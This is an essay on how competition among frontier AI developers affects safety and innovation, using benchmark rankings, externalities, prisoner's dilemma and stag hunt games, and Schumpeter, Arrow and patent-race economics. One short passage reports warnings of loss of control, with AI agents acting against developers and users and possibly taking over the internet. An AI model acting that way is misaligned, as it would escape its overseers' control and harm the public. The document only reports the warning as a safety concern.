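# Effects of competitive pressure between AI developers on safety and innovation

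## Who is competing, for what, and how this could affect safety

A small number of companies are competing to build and sell the most capable AI systems. In most ways, this is like competition in any other industry. The companies want the same customers, money and skilled staff, and each watches what the others release. Unusually, several of the people who run these companies warn that their own products could do enormous harm. Preventing that harm takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead.

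A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its safety effort is the time, money, staff and computing power it uses to make a model less likely to cause harm, even though doing so reduces its speed or revenue. Competitive pressure is how much the developer stands to lose by moving more slowly or more carefully than its rivals.

### The competitors

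The news site Axios lists four leading companies (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*): Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. Meta and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, are trying to catch up.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compares models on its Intelligence Index, a single score that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, compared with a median of 40 for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62, five points above a predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon is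 third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

So four points separate the best public models of the top three companies in this ranking. That is not much of a lead, given that Google's own best score rose by eleven points between October 27 and November 18. At the start of September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Google's best model ranked tenth, and Meta's chief AI officer was asking "gemini who?" in public after a new Meta model passed everything Google had on the market. Eleven weeks later Google was third. (Artificial Analysis revised the index in between, so the two rankings do not come from quite the same test.)

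Which developer is ahead also depends on who is measuring. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the index of the research group Epoch AI. The commentator Parekh (2026), comparing Anthropic and OpenAI in the newsletter piece *AI*, gives both models' score on that index as about 174. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test with tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance.

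The gap between the leader and the developers behind it is even harder to measure. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model run, so that anyone can download them. In late October the best model of this kind, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been published, trailed the leader by 12 points on Artificial Analysis's revised index. Before the revision, the gap had been 3 points. These scores also exclude models that companies have not released. OpenAI has an internal model that scores higher on the company's own measure than anything it sells, Parekh notes, and its rivals can only guess what that model can do.

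### What they compete for

Developers compete most obviously for revenue. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at close to $70 billion, at the rates of late November 2026. A period with weaker models quickly affects a developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, treats this as a slowdown and connects it with a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals' models.

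Much of the money goes to computing power. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on it and OpenAI about $750 billion, each more than ten times the company's annual revenue. Commitments of that size make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, so both companies have good reason to fear a year of slow growth.

AI developers therefore compete for investors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that the winner of this contest would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned a day later that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. Companies can resist this pressure, or at least delay giving in to it.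 Berkowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share sale in 2026 on the grounds that the company had too much safety work to do.

AI companies also compete to be first. Economists use the term first-mover advantage for the lasting gain in users, data or revenue that a company gets by releasing before its rivals. AI companies do not know whether this gain will be ordinary or enormous. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up its own AI research, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If AI can speed up research in this way, a lead of a few months could keep growing. If it cannot, Google's climb from tenth to third is a better guide to how long a lead lasts.

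### Faster progress and riskier progress

People who argue about AI competition often conflate two questions: whether it speeds up innovation, and whether it changes the risk that comes with each advance.

Whether rivalry speeds up development and whether it changes the risk from each generation of models are separate questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, and that rivalry doubles the pace from two generations a year to four. The chance of an accident in a given year rises from about 2% to about 4%. But the chance of an accident on the way to a fixed level of capability, say ten generations from now, stays just under 10%, although the world reaches that level sooner. If rivalry instead leaves the pace unchanged but makes developers skimp on testing, raising the risk per generation to 2%, the chance of an accident over those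 ten generations is about 18%, however long they take. Rivalry could also lower the risk if it led developers to test more.

A faster pace of development could by itself make each generation of AI models riskier, because it leaves governments and outside researchers less time to prepare for the next one. Speed and safety may be more closely linked inside a company. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which resources a firm uses to move faster are unavailable for safety. This assumption is reasonable for a company with a fixed number of chips and engineers, but it fits less well where the same work makes an AI model both safer and easier to sell.

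### Who bears the harm

Some of the harm from AI models falls on the customers who pay for them, usually through unreliable output. Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time. (This does not mean that 59% of its answers were wrong.) Hong gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Customers notice failures like these. They can test a model before they buy it, compare it with others and leave, so a developer that ignores unreliability loses sales.

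Other harm falls on people who neither built the model nor bought it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal has little reason to stop using it, and the hospital can't take its business elsewhere because it isn't a customer. Governments have sometimes stepped in to address this kind of risk. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that there was time to assess it.

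Loss of control is the extreme case, in which a model acts against the wishes of its developer and users and nobody can stop it. Berkowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors, alongside more usual warnings, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

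In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million and prevent, on average, $200 million of damage, $10 million of which would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost business. If the developer skips the testing, it gains $40 million on average and everyone else loses $190 million. A developer that publishes a method for making models safer creates a beneficial externality, because its rivals can use the method for free. This is a reason to expect developers to do too little of such work.

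A monopolist facing the same figures would also skip the month of testing. A competitor can raise the cost of that month, because customers may go elsewhere while the testing runs. It can also lower the cost if customers would leave a company that skipped the testing, but for that they have to know about the testing and care about the harm. Market pressure therefore works far more directly on harm to customers than on harm to third parties, which is why the distinction matters so much to the dispute.

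Lawsuits, new laws and bad publicity make a developer bear part of the damage it causes, and a large enough catastrophe would harm that developer too. But as Dziuda points out in UChicago News, it would also harm the companies that had held back, so holding back protects them less than it might seem to.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how rivalry could lead developers to an outcome that none of them wants. In a simple case, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a developer, all things considered, which can include more than profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires it to balance its shareholders'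 financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the goal of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The tool for solving such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for anybody.

Here is one version of the game, with A's result first in each cell.

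| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being hasty. A therefore does better by 1 by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to be hasty and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

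Only changing the payoffs helps. Good intentions and better communication do not solve the problem, because A would do better by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful. Suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any developer that rushes. A developer that rushes against a careful rival now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. Against a rival that rushes, it gets −1 by rushing and 0 by being careful, so both developers choose to be careful. But if the regulator can penalize only A, then A is careful and gets 0, while B rushes and gets 4.

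Now change a single number. Let a hasty developer with a careful rival earn 2 where it earned 4 before.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is hasty** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A now prefers care, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B is hasty, A still prefers haste, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. So there are two Nash equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are hasty. Which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. This game is called a stag hunt, after an old story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

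Let *p* be A's trust in B, measured as the probability A assigns to B being careful. A then gets 3*p* on average by being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, by being hasty, so being careful is better for A when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages are 3*p* for care and 1 + 3*p* for haste, so haste is better however much A trusts B.

Cooperation in the stag hunt gets harder with more players. If A has three rivals, and one hasty rival is enough to spoil the outcome for careful developers, A does better by being careful only if there is a better than even chance that all three rivals will be careful. If the rivals decide independently, A needs nearly 80% confidence in each.

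Both games are simplified. In practice, developers choose again with every model and can punish a rival that rushed last time, they can be more or less careful, and nobody knows the real payoffs. The tables also leave out everyone who is not a developer. If both companies rushed and each had a payoff of 3.5, they would face no dilemma and would not want a rule against rushing, but outsiders would still bear the damage.

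Even so, much of the dispute over AI competition is about which game the developers are playing. In these tables, that depends on whether rushing while a rival is careful has a payoff above 3. A lasting first-mover advantage raises that payoff, while customers who punish failures and rivals who can catch up in weeks lower it. The companies' public statements don't settle which game it is. The heads of all four leading developers endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but a player in either game might sincerely do so, since in both games the payoff is 3 if both players are careful and 1 if both rush.

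Some argue that AI competition is mostly a prisoner's dilemma and makes AI more dangerous, because rivals cut safety effort in response to one another until all are less safe than any of them would like (a "race to the bottom"). Others argue that competition makes AI safer, because customers, staff and the public reward care, and rivals then improve their safety practices to keep up with one another (a "race to the top"). A third view is that neither is true in general, and that the effect depends on conditions such as how large the risk is, how close the rivals are to each other and to their goal, and how much they can see of each other's work.

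## Schumpeter's argument that competition drives innovation

Economists' debate over whether rivalry speeds up innovation usually starts with Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950). People often cite him for the claim that competition drives innovation, and he did believe that one kind of competition drives almost all economic progress. But he did not believe that more competitors mean more innovation. He thought that the kind of market that economists held up as ideal, with many small firms and free entry, would produce very little that was new.

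### New firms and the power loom

Schumpeter published *The Theory of Economic Development* in German in 1911 and in English in 1934. He begins with an imaginary economy in which firms make the same goods in the same way every year. Competition has pushed prices down until receipts just cover costs, including a wage for the owner, and leave no further profit. More people and more savings would make this economy larger without changing it, just as adding mail coaches, he remarks in a footnote, would never produce a railway.

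Schumpeter attributes change to new combinations of existing labor and materials. These can produce a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials, or a new way of organizing an industry, such as creating or breaking up a monopoly. The entrepreneur is the person who puts a new combination into practice. Entrepreneurs need not have invented anything, and they usually borrow the money, so the lender carries the risk. They usually found new firms alongside the old ones, which is why the people who build railways are generally not the owners of stagecoaches.

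His main example is the power loom. Suppose every textile firm weaves by hand, and an entrepreneur installs looms that let one worker make as much cloth as six did before. The price of cloth still reflects the cost of hand weaving, so the new firm makes a profit. This assumes that the extra cloth doesn't push the price down too far, that the looms cost less than the five workers they replace, and that the firm's own purchases don't make labor and materials much more expensive. Other people see the profit and copy the method. Output rises, some of the old firms fail, and the price of cloth falls until it just covers the new, lower cost, leaving no profit. *Schumpeter's new combinations* (Kurz, 2012), a study of the first German edition, quotes Schumpeter's description of profits as "the child and the victim of development".

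Imitation passes the loom's benefit on to customers, but it also ends the profit that made the loom worth introducing. If rivals could copy the loom on the day it was introduced, nobody would have much reason to borrow money to introduce it. Schumpeter returned to this problem three decades later.

### Large firms and creative destruction

Schumpeter (1950), in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942, proposes checking whether big business had slowed progress by calculating how many hours an American worker had to work to buy each of the things workers typically bought, from 1899 onward. He found that the hours needed fell at least as fast in the age of giant companies as before it. He traced the goods that had improved most to large companies, not to firms in crowded markets.

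Some scholars therefore speak of two Schumpeters, one who admired founders and one who admired corporations. Kurz agrees with those who think Schumpeter kept revising a single theory, and the English edition of the earlier book supports this view. Schumpeter already says there that great combines are growing in all countries and that introducing new things will increasingly become an internal matter for a single company. In both books, the innovator profits by being temporarily ahead of everyone else. In the later book, the innovator is often a corporation with a research department whose staff know that their living depends on finding improvements.

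Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for the process in which new products and methods drive out old ones and the firms that depend on them. This process led him to see competition differently from most economists, who studied firms that sell similar things and undercut one another on price. He thought price competition mattered little compared with "the competition from the new commodity, the new technology", which threatens a firm's existence and not just its profit margin. He likened competition from new products and technologies to bombarding a door, and price competition to forcing it open.

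Retail was one of Schumpeter's examples. If another small grocer opens in a street that already has several, each grocer has fewer customers, and they may all raise prices to cover their costs, so an extra competitor can make things worse. The trade is transformed by new kinds of retailer: the department store, the chain store, the mail-order house and the supermarket. Counting the shops in a street would not detect this kind of competition.

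Competition from a new product can affect businesses before the product exists. "It disciplines before it attacks," Schumpeter wrote, and a businessman can feel this pressure even if he is alone in his field and government investigators can't find a single competitor. Schumpeter did not think the threat disciplines every business. A small grocer can see a supermarket coming but be unable to respond, because the supermarket sells goods at the price the grocer pays for them.

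His best case is the Aluminum Company of America, which was for a long time the only American producer. According to Schumpeter's figures in the book's next chapter, the price of its basic product fell between 1890 and 1929 to about 12% of its starting level, or to under 9% after adjusting for changes in the general price level. Output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. The company's patent protection had ended in 1909. Critics still called it a monopoly, and Schumpeter replied that they were assuming many small firms would have done the research equally well. That is a fair reply, but he was making the opposite assumption. One company can't settle the question without a comparison, and he conceded a chapter later that capitalism can't be tested in a laboratory.

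### Temporary monopoly profit

Schumpeter argued that firms will develop something new only if they have some protection against imitators, because development is expensive and they don't know what will have changed by the time it is finished. Economists accepted patents, temporary secrecy and long contracts as legitimate protection. He argued that several practices they condemned serve the same purpose, such as charging high prices at first to recover an investment quickly, or building spare capacity to deter rivals. He compared such protection to the brakes that let cars travel "faster than they otherwise would".

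Free entry is good for customers when firms all make familiar things, but it can be bad for them when the thing is new. Schumpeter wrote that perfectly free entry into a new field "may make it impossible to enter it ...". The profit from a temporary monopoly pays for the innovation, and the hope of an unusually large profit motivates many more attempts than succeed. He noted that even in the prosperous 1920s, about half of American corporations made a loss, no profit, or a profit too small to have justified the effort if they had foreseen it. The few spectacular successes kept attracting money for the rest.

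Schumpeter did not defend monopoly as such. He agreed with the textbooks that an ordinary cartel, which improves nothing, raises prices and restricts output, and he thought a cartel system covering the whole economy might "sabotage all progress". He accepted that some regulation could be justified, though he doubted that most agencies were capable of it. He also thought that lasting monopolies were very rare without government support. Outside public utilities, he argued, a single seller could keep that position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist. Many firms entered the American car industry after the easy profits ended around 1916, but most had gone by 1925, and three came to make over 80% of sales. In his account, those three kept improving their cars because any failure to do so would have brought in new competitors.

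### Arrow's reply

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether the amount a firm is willing to spend on an invention depends on how much competition it faces. He showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor who sells to a competitive industry.

In an example with invented numbers, customers buy 100 − *P* units of a product at price *P*. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut that to 50.

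Suppose first that many firms make the product. Competition holds the price at 60, customers buy 40 units, and no firm makes a profit. An inventor with a patent can charge these firms a royalty of up to 10 per unit, above which they would go back to the old method. The inventor earns 10 × 40, or 400.

Now suppose one firm has the whole market and nobody else can enter. With the old method, its profit is (*P* − 60)(100 − *P*), which is highest at a price of 80, where it sells 20 units and earns 400. With the invention, its best price is 75, where it sells 25 units at a margin of 25 and earns 625. The invention is therefore worth 625 − 400, or 225, to the monopolist. If it costs 300 to develop, only the inventor in the competitive market goes ahead.

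Most of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it was already earning, which economists call the replacement effect. Arrow proved that, under his assumptions, the monopolist's gain is always the smaller of the two. It can never exceed the cost saving on the units the monopolist sells after the invention, which here is 10 × 25, or 250. A monopolist restricts output to keep its price up, so it saves on fewer units.

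A secure monopolist's incentive to innovate is weakest, relative to the inventor's, when the improvement is small. If the new method cut the cost from 60 to 10, the best price for a sole seller would be 55. This is already below 60, so the old method would no longer limit what the inventor can charge. The inventor would earn 45 × 45, or 2,025, and the secure monopolist would gain 1,625. The gap between them would widen from 175 to 400, which equals the monopolist's old profit, but the ratio of the inventor's gain to the monopolist's would fall from almost 1.8 to 1.25.

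Schumpeter had answered a similar-sounding charge, that large firms suppress inventions to protect their old machinery. A sensible firm, he said, ignores money already spent and adopts whatever will earn more from now on. The monopolist in the example would do the same if someone gave it the invention, since its profit would rise from 400 to 625. Schumpeter's answer does not refute Arrow's point, which concerns how much the firm would pay to get the invention in the first place.

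Schumpeter's argument is stronger when rivals can copy an invention. Arrow assumed that the inventor can collect the full royalty, and he granted that monopoly might do better if inventors in competitive markets cannot. In the example, if every firm could copy the invention for free, the price would fall to 50 and the inventor would earn nothing, while the secure monopolist would still gain 225. The inventor has to keep at least 56% of the 400 for competition to give the stronger incentive. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a review of this literature, Gilbert (2006) similarly concludes that more competitive markets usually give more incentive to innovate where innovators get exclusive rights, and usually less where they don't. He found some support for this in studies of real industries, but also important exceptions in the theory.

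Baker (2007) notes in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* that economists often use Schumpeter's name for the view that monopoly favors innovation and Arrow's for the view that competition does. These labels exaggerate the disagreement. Arrow used "monopoly" to mean a firm that nobody can challenge. Schumpeter mostly wrote about firms with a temporary lead, open to challenge by the next innovator, and Arrow counted such firms as closer to competition.

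### Gilbert and Newbery's answer

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that another firm can challenge. The numbers in the example stay the same, but an outside firm, the entrant, is now trying to make the same invention, and whichever firm succeeds first receives a patent.

If the entrant wins, it can make the product for 50 and sell it for just under 60, a price the monopolist can't match without losing money. The entrant sells 40 units and earns about 400, and the monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist wins, it keeps the market to itself and earns 625. The invention is therefore worth 625 to the monopolist and only about 400 to the entrant, so the monopolist will outspend the entrant to get it.

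| Who might invent | Profit with the invention | Profit without it | Value of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor selling to a competitive industry | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Secure monopolist | 625 | 400 | 225 |
| Entrant challenging a monopolist | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Monopolist who would lose to the entrant | 625 | 0 | 625 |

The two monopolists in the table have the same customers, the same costs and the same profit if they invent. They differ only in the competitive pressure they face. If they don't invent, the secure monopolist still earns 400, while the threatened one loses everything. The secure monopolist therefore has the weakest incentive to invent in the table, and the threatened one has the strongest. Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, makes a related point about models of economic growth. A patent holder who knows that her patent will become obsolete whatever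 she does has no old profit to protect, and so has no reason to hold back.

The result also holds without a price war. Suppose that the two firms each choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. If the entrant succeeded, the price would be 70, and the entrant would earn 400 and the old monopolist 100. The monopolist would have 525 at stake, still more than the entrant's 400. A single firm with the better method can generally earn more than two rivals combined, because the rivals compete some of the profit away. The monopolist has more at stake because it would lose that extra profit if the entrant succeeded.

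This supports Schumpeter's remark that competition disciplines before it attacks, since the threat of entry produces the invention. Customers may not benefit much, however. If the threatened monopolist wins, it keeps its monopoly and the price drops from 80 to 75, compared with about 60 if the entrant wins.

Some evidence suggests that leading firms stay in front. The economist Kiedaisch, who builds on Gilbert and Newbery's mechanism, cites figures that firms among the top 200 in 1976 still accounted for more than 35% of all American research and development spending in 2003. Kiedaisch also cites a survey by Le Bas and Scellato, who classed 25 of 33 recent papers as finding that the same firms tend to keep innovating, and 2 as finding little of this. But we would see the same pattern if large firms simply had better laboratories, as Schumpeter thought they did.

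The theory also holds only under certain conditions. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that it works only if firms cannot transfer patents. In the example, an entrant that won the patent could sell it to the monopolist for between 400 and 625, and both would be better off. The monopoly would survive, but the entrant might have done the inventing. The monopolist's advantage also disappears for large inventions. If the new method cuts the cost to 10, the entrant can charge its ideal price of 55 without being undercut by a firm using the old method, and the invention is worth 2,025 to either firm.

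The outcome of a patent race also depends on luck. Gilbert and Newbery's model leaves luck out, so even a tiny advantage lets the leader shut out its rival, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) points out. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) makes the timing of success uncertain and finds that the incumbent wins the patent less than half the time. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profit until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than the entrant. Arrow's replacement effect therefore applies again, even though the monopolist is under threat.

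### Harm outside the market

Schumpeter acknowledged that innovation hurts people. In the first edition of his 1911 book, as Kurz recounts, he wrote of "the cries of the crushed" under the wheels of the new. Hand weavers lose their work, stagecoach owners lose their business, and banks lose what they lent to both. He even saw a case for slowing the collapse of a dying industry so that its decline is orderly. But these losers are all in the market, as owners, workers or lenders. They lose because customers have found something they like better, and those customers gain from the same change.

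In 1942 Schumpeter measured success by total output, and he warned in a footnote that a judgment about economic performance is not a moral one. In 1911 he had gone a little further, writing that whether development brings well-being or misery depends on its "concrete content". He wrote little about harm to third parties in either book.

Arrow also left such people out, measuring an invention's social benefit as the total gain to consumers and the inventor. In the example with the smaller invention, this benefit would be 450 if everyone could buy the product at its new cost of 50, and the inventor receives at most 400 of it. Arrow concluded that even competitive markets reward invention too little, and that governments should pay for more research.

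Suppose the cheaper method also poisons a river and causes 500 in damage to people downstream. They don't buy the product, make it or license the patent, so none of the figures in the table change. The inventor still earns 400, and the threatened monopolist still has 625 at stake. The monopolist will therefore spend just as much to get the invention first, even though it now does more harm than good.

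## How Schumpeter's ideas were applied to technology races

Arrow's example and Gilbert and Newbery's show how much an invention is worth to a firm, but not how fast the firm will pursue it or how that speed depends on rivals. In the late 1970s, economists began to study this with models of technology races. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) described a conflict between the tradition of Adam Smith, which favors competitive markets, and that of Schumpeter, in which firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. Loury asked how much competition gives the best results.

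### The patent race

In Loury's model, several identical firms compete for one prize, such as a patent, and the first to succeed gets all of it. A firm that spends more succeeds sooner on average, but luck also matters. A firm's speed is its hazard rate, which is its chance per year of succeeding if it has not already done so. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 takes two years on average to succeed.

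Lee and Wilde (1980), in an article with almost the same title, kept Loury's race but assumed that firms pay for research as they go, until somebody wins. Suppose there are two firms with hazard rates *h* and *k*. The prize is *V*, the first firm's research costs *c* per year, and *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a payment is worth for each year of delay. The first firm's payoff, on average, is

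(*hV* − *c*) / (*r* + *h* + *k*)

The numerator is the firm's average gain per year of the race, which is its chance of winning that year times the prize, minus its costs. Dividing by the denominator turns this yearly amount into a total. For example, an income of $1 a year that has a 10% chance per year of ending is worth $1 / 0.1, or $10. The race ends at the rate *h* + *k*, and discounting has the same effect as a further chance *r* of ending, so the yearly gain is divided by *h* + *k* + *r*.

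In an example with invented numbers, the prize is 2, the discount rate is 0.1 and the yearly cost is *h*²/2, so going twice as fast costs four times as much per year.

| | Each firm's hazard rate | Average wait for the invention | Each firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.54 | 22 months | 1.46 |
| Two firms acting jointly | 0.40 | 15 months | 0.80 |
| Two firms racing | 1.36 | 4 months | 0.64 |
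| Three firms racing | 1.61 | 2.5 months | 0.39 |

Two firms that could make a binding agreement would each choose a speed of 0.4. Without an agreement, a firm that speeds up to 1 while its rival stays at 0.4 raises its own payoff from 0.80 to 1.00 and lowers its rival's to 0.48. The rival then has reason to speed up too, and in the only Nash equilibrium, both choose about 1.36.

At that point each firm still has an even chance of winning, as it did at 0.4. The prize arrives sooner, which raises its average value to each firm from 0.89 to 0.96, but average spending per firm rises from 0.09 to 0.33. Most of the firms' extra effort cancels out. When a firm speeds up, part of its gain is a prize its rival would otherwise have won, and the firm has no reason to count its rival's loss.

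Loury assumed that firms pay the whole cost at the start, whereas Lee and Wilde assumed running costs. With the same numbers, a third firm lowers each firm's hazard rate from 0.71 to 0.66 under Loury's assumption but raises it from 1.36 to 1.61 under Lee and Wilde's. More rivals make an upfront investment less attractive because a firm loses its money if somebody else wins. With running costs, a firm can stop paying as soon as anyone wins. More rivals also reduce the value of still being in an unfinished race, so the firm has less to lose by ending it quickly. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit to computing power years ahead but pay their researchers every month. Under either assumption, the invention comes sooner when more firms compete.

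Whether inventing something sooner is better for society depends on how much it benefits people other than the winner. Loury concluded that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society, but he didn't count benefits that the winner can't collect. In the example, the racing pace is better than the agreed pace if the invention is worth more than about 6.3 to society as a whole, a little over three times the prize. The racing pace would be ideal if the invention were worth about 20. Benefits that large would support Arrow's view that markets reward invention too little, and a race would partly make up for this.

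### Races in stages

Strictly speaking, no firm can be ahead in these races. Doraszelski (2003) traces this to the assumption that a firm's hazard rate, its chance of succeeding at a given moment if it hasn't already, depends only on its current effort. Under this assumption past research is irrelevant, so a firm that has worked on a problem for ten years is no closer to solving it than one that has just started.

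*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues, lets a firm's past research affect its current chance of success. In one of its models, that chance grows with experience, and research is profitable for one firm but loses money for two if both continue to the end. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately. Both can work out that the early starter will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against an active rival. The early starter won't quit after that, so the late starter would eventually have to, and it saves money by dropping out now.

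A follower stays in the race if it has a chance of taking the lead. It can have that chance when research has stages, because it may get lucky and finish a stage first. It can also have that chance when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because it may catch up before the leader can react. As this delay shrinks to zero, the follower again gives up at the start.

Lee and Wilde's race can show the effect of stages if each firm now needs two successes to win, while the prize, discount rate and costs stay the same.

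| Position | Firm A's hazard rate | Firm B's hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both need two successes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A needs one, B needs two | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Both need one success | 1.36 | 1.36 |

When A pulls ahead, it speeds up a little and B slows down. B then has just under a one-in-five chance of winning, and its place in the race is worth only 0.13. B would quit if continuing required a new laboratory that cost more than that. But if B catches up, A's hazard rate rises by more than half and B's nearly triples.

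Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that in a two-stage race the leader does more research than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower draws level. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that effort increases as the gap narrows. In an earlier thesis, Vickers (1985) studied a contest like a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. The firms work hard only when they are close. Once one has a lead, both ease off considerably, and the leader will very probably win. In Vickers's version with a fixed finishing line, firms work hardest when they are close to each other and near the end. The three leading AI developers, four points apart on Artificial Analysis's index, are in roughly the position where these models predict the most effort, at least if they believe the finish is near.

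In a technology race, the follower sometimes spends more than the leader. Doraszelski found this in a model where the chance of success depends on both current spending and accumulated knowledge. As Gilbert explains in his review, a leader with a large stock of knowledge can "rest on its laurels" and wait for that knowledge to produce a result. Whether this happens depends on how much each additional year of experience adds. If each year adds less than the one before, the follower always outspends the leader. So we can't predict from the theory alone whether a lead will grow or shrink.

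Thompson and Kuhn developed a way to identify patent races from real patents and found that they are common, particularly in information technology. They also found that winning a race causes a firm to do more follow-on innovation, which stays closer to the original patent. This fits the idea that a lead helps a firm get further ahead. However, a patent also gives the winner a legal right that the losers lack, and a developer doesn't get such a right merely by releasing a model first.

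### The inverted-U

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction. Their early work put Schumpeter's argument in mathematical form. In it, outsiders make all the innovations, and stronger competition slows growth because it reduces the monopoly profits that innovators hope to earn. But by the end of the 1990s, several studies of real companies had found that innovation increases with competition.

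Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that innovation follows an inverted U, rising with competition up to a point and then falling. The economist F. M. Scherer had found a curve of this shape in 1967 among large American companies, but no existing model of competition explained it.

In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A firm that falls behind can catch up through research or by copying. In an example with invented profits, a leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms earn 45 each if competition is mild and they can keep their prices up, but 10 each if it is fierce and they undercut each other.

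A firm that is level with its rival gains 55 by pulling ahead under mild competition and 90 under fierce competition. Fierce competition gives it more reason to innovate because staying level is so much less profitable. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A laggard has less reason to innovate under fierce competition, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. Catching up is then worth 10, compared with 45 under mild competition. They call this the Schumpeterian effect.

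For level firms, then, competition weakens Arrow's replacement effect, because they have less old profit to replace.

Which force is stronger depends on how many industries are level. Where competition is mild, level firms have little reason to pull ahead and laggards have good reason to catch up, so most industries are level most of the time. More competition then mostly affects level firms and speeds up innovation. Where competition is fierce, one of the level firms soon pulls ahead and laggards hardly try to catch up, so most industries have a leader and a laggard. More competition then mostly discourages laggards, which slows innovation. The model produces this inverted-U only within a middle range of ease of copying. Innovation rises with competition throughout if copying is easier than that, and falls throughout if it is harder.

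The model assumes that a laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances, so a leader can never be more than one step ahead and has no reason to do research. This simplification matters for AI because the most successful developers keep improving their models. In practice, leads can also last for several generations, and a leader may fear losing its position well before a rival draws level.

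To test the theory, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin in the industry, so a value of 1 means firms cannot charge more than their costs. This gave them 354 observations, each for one industry in one year.

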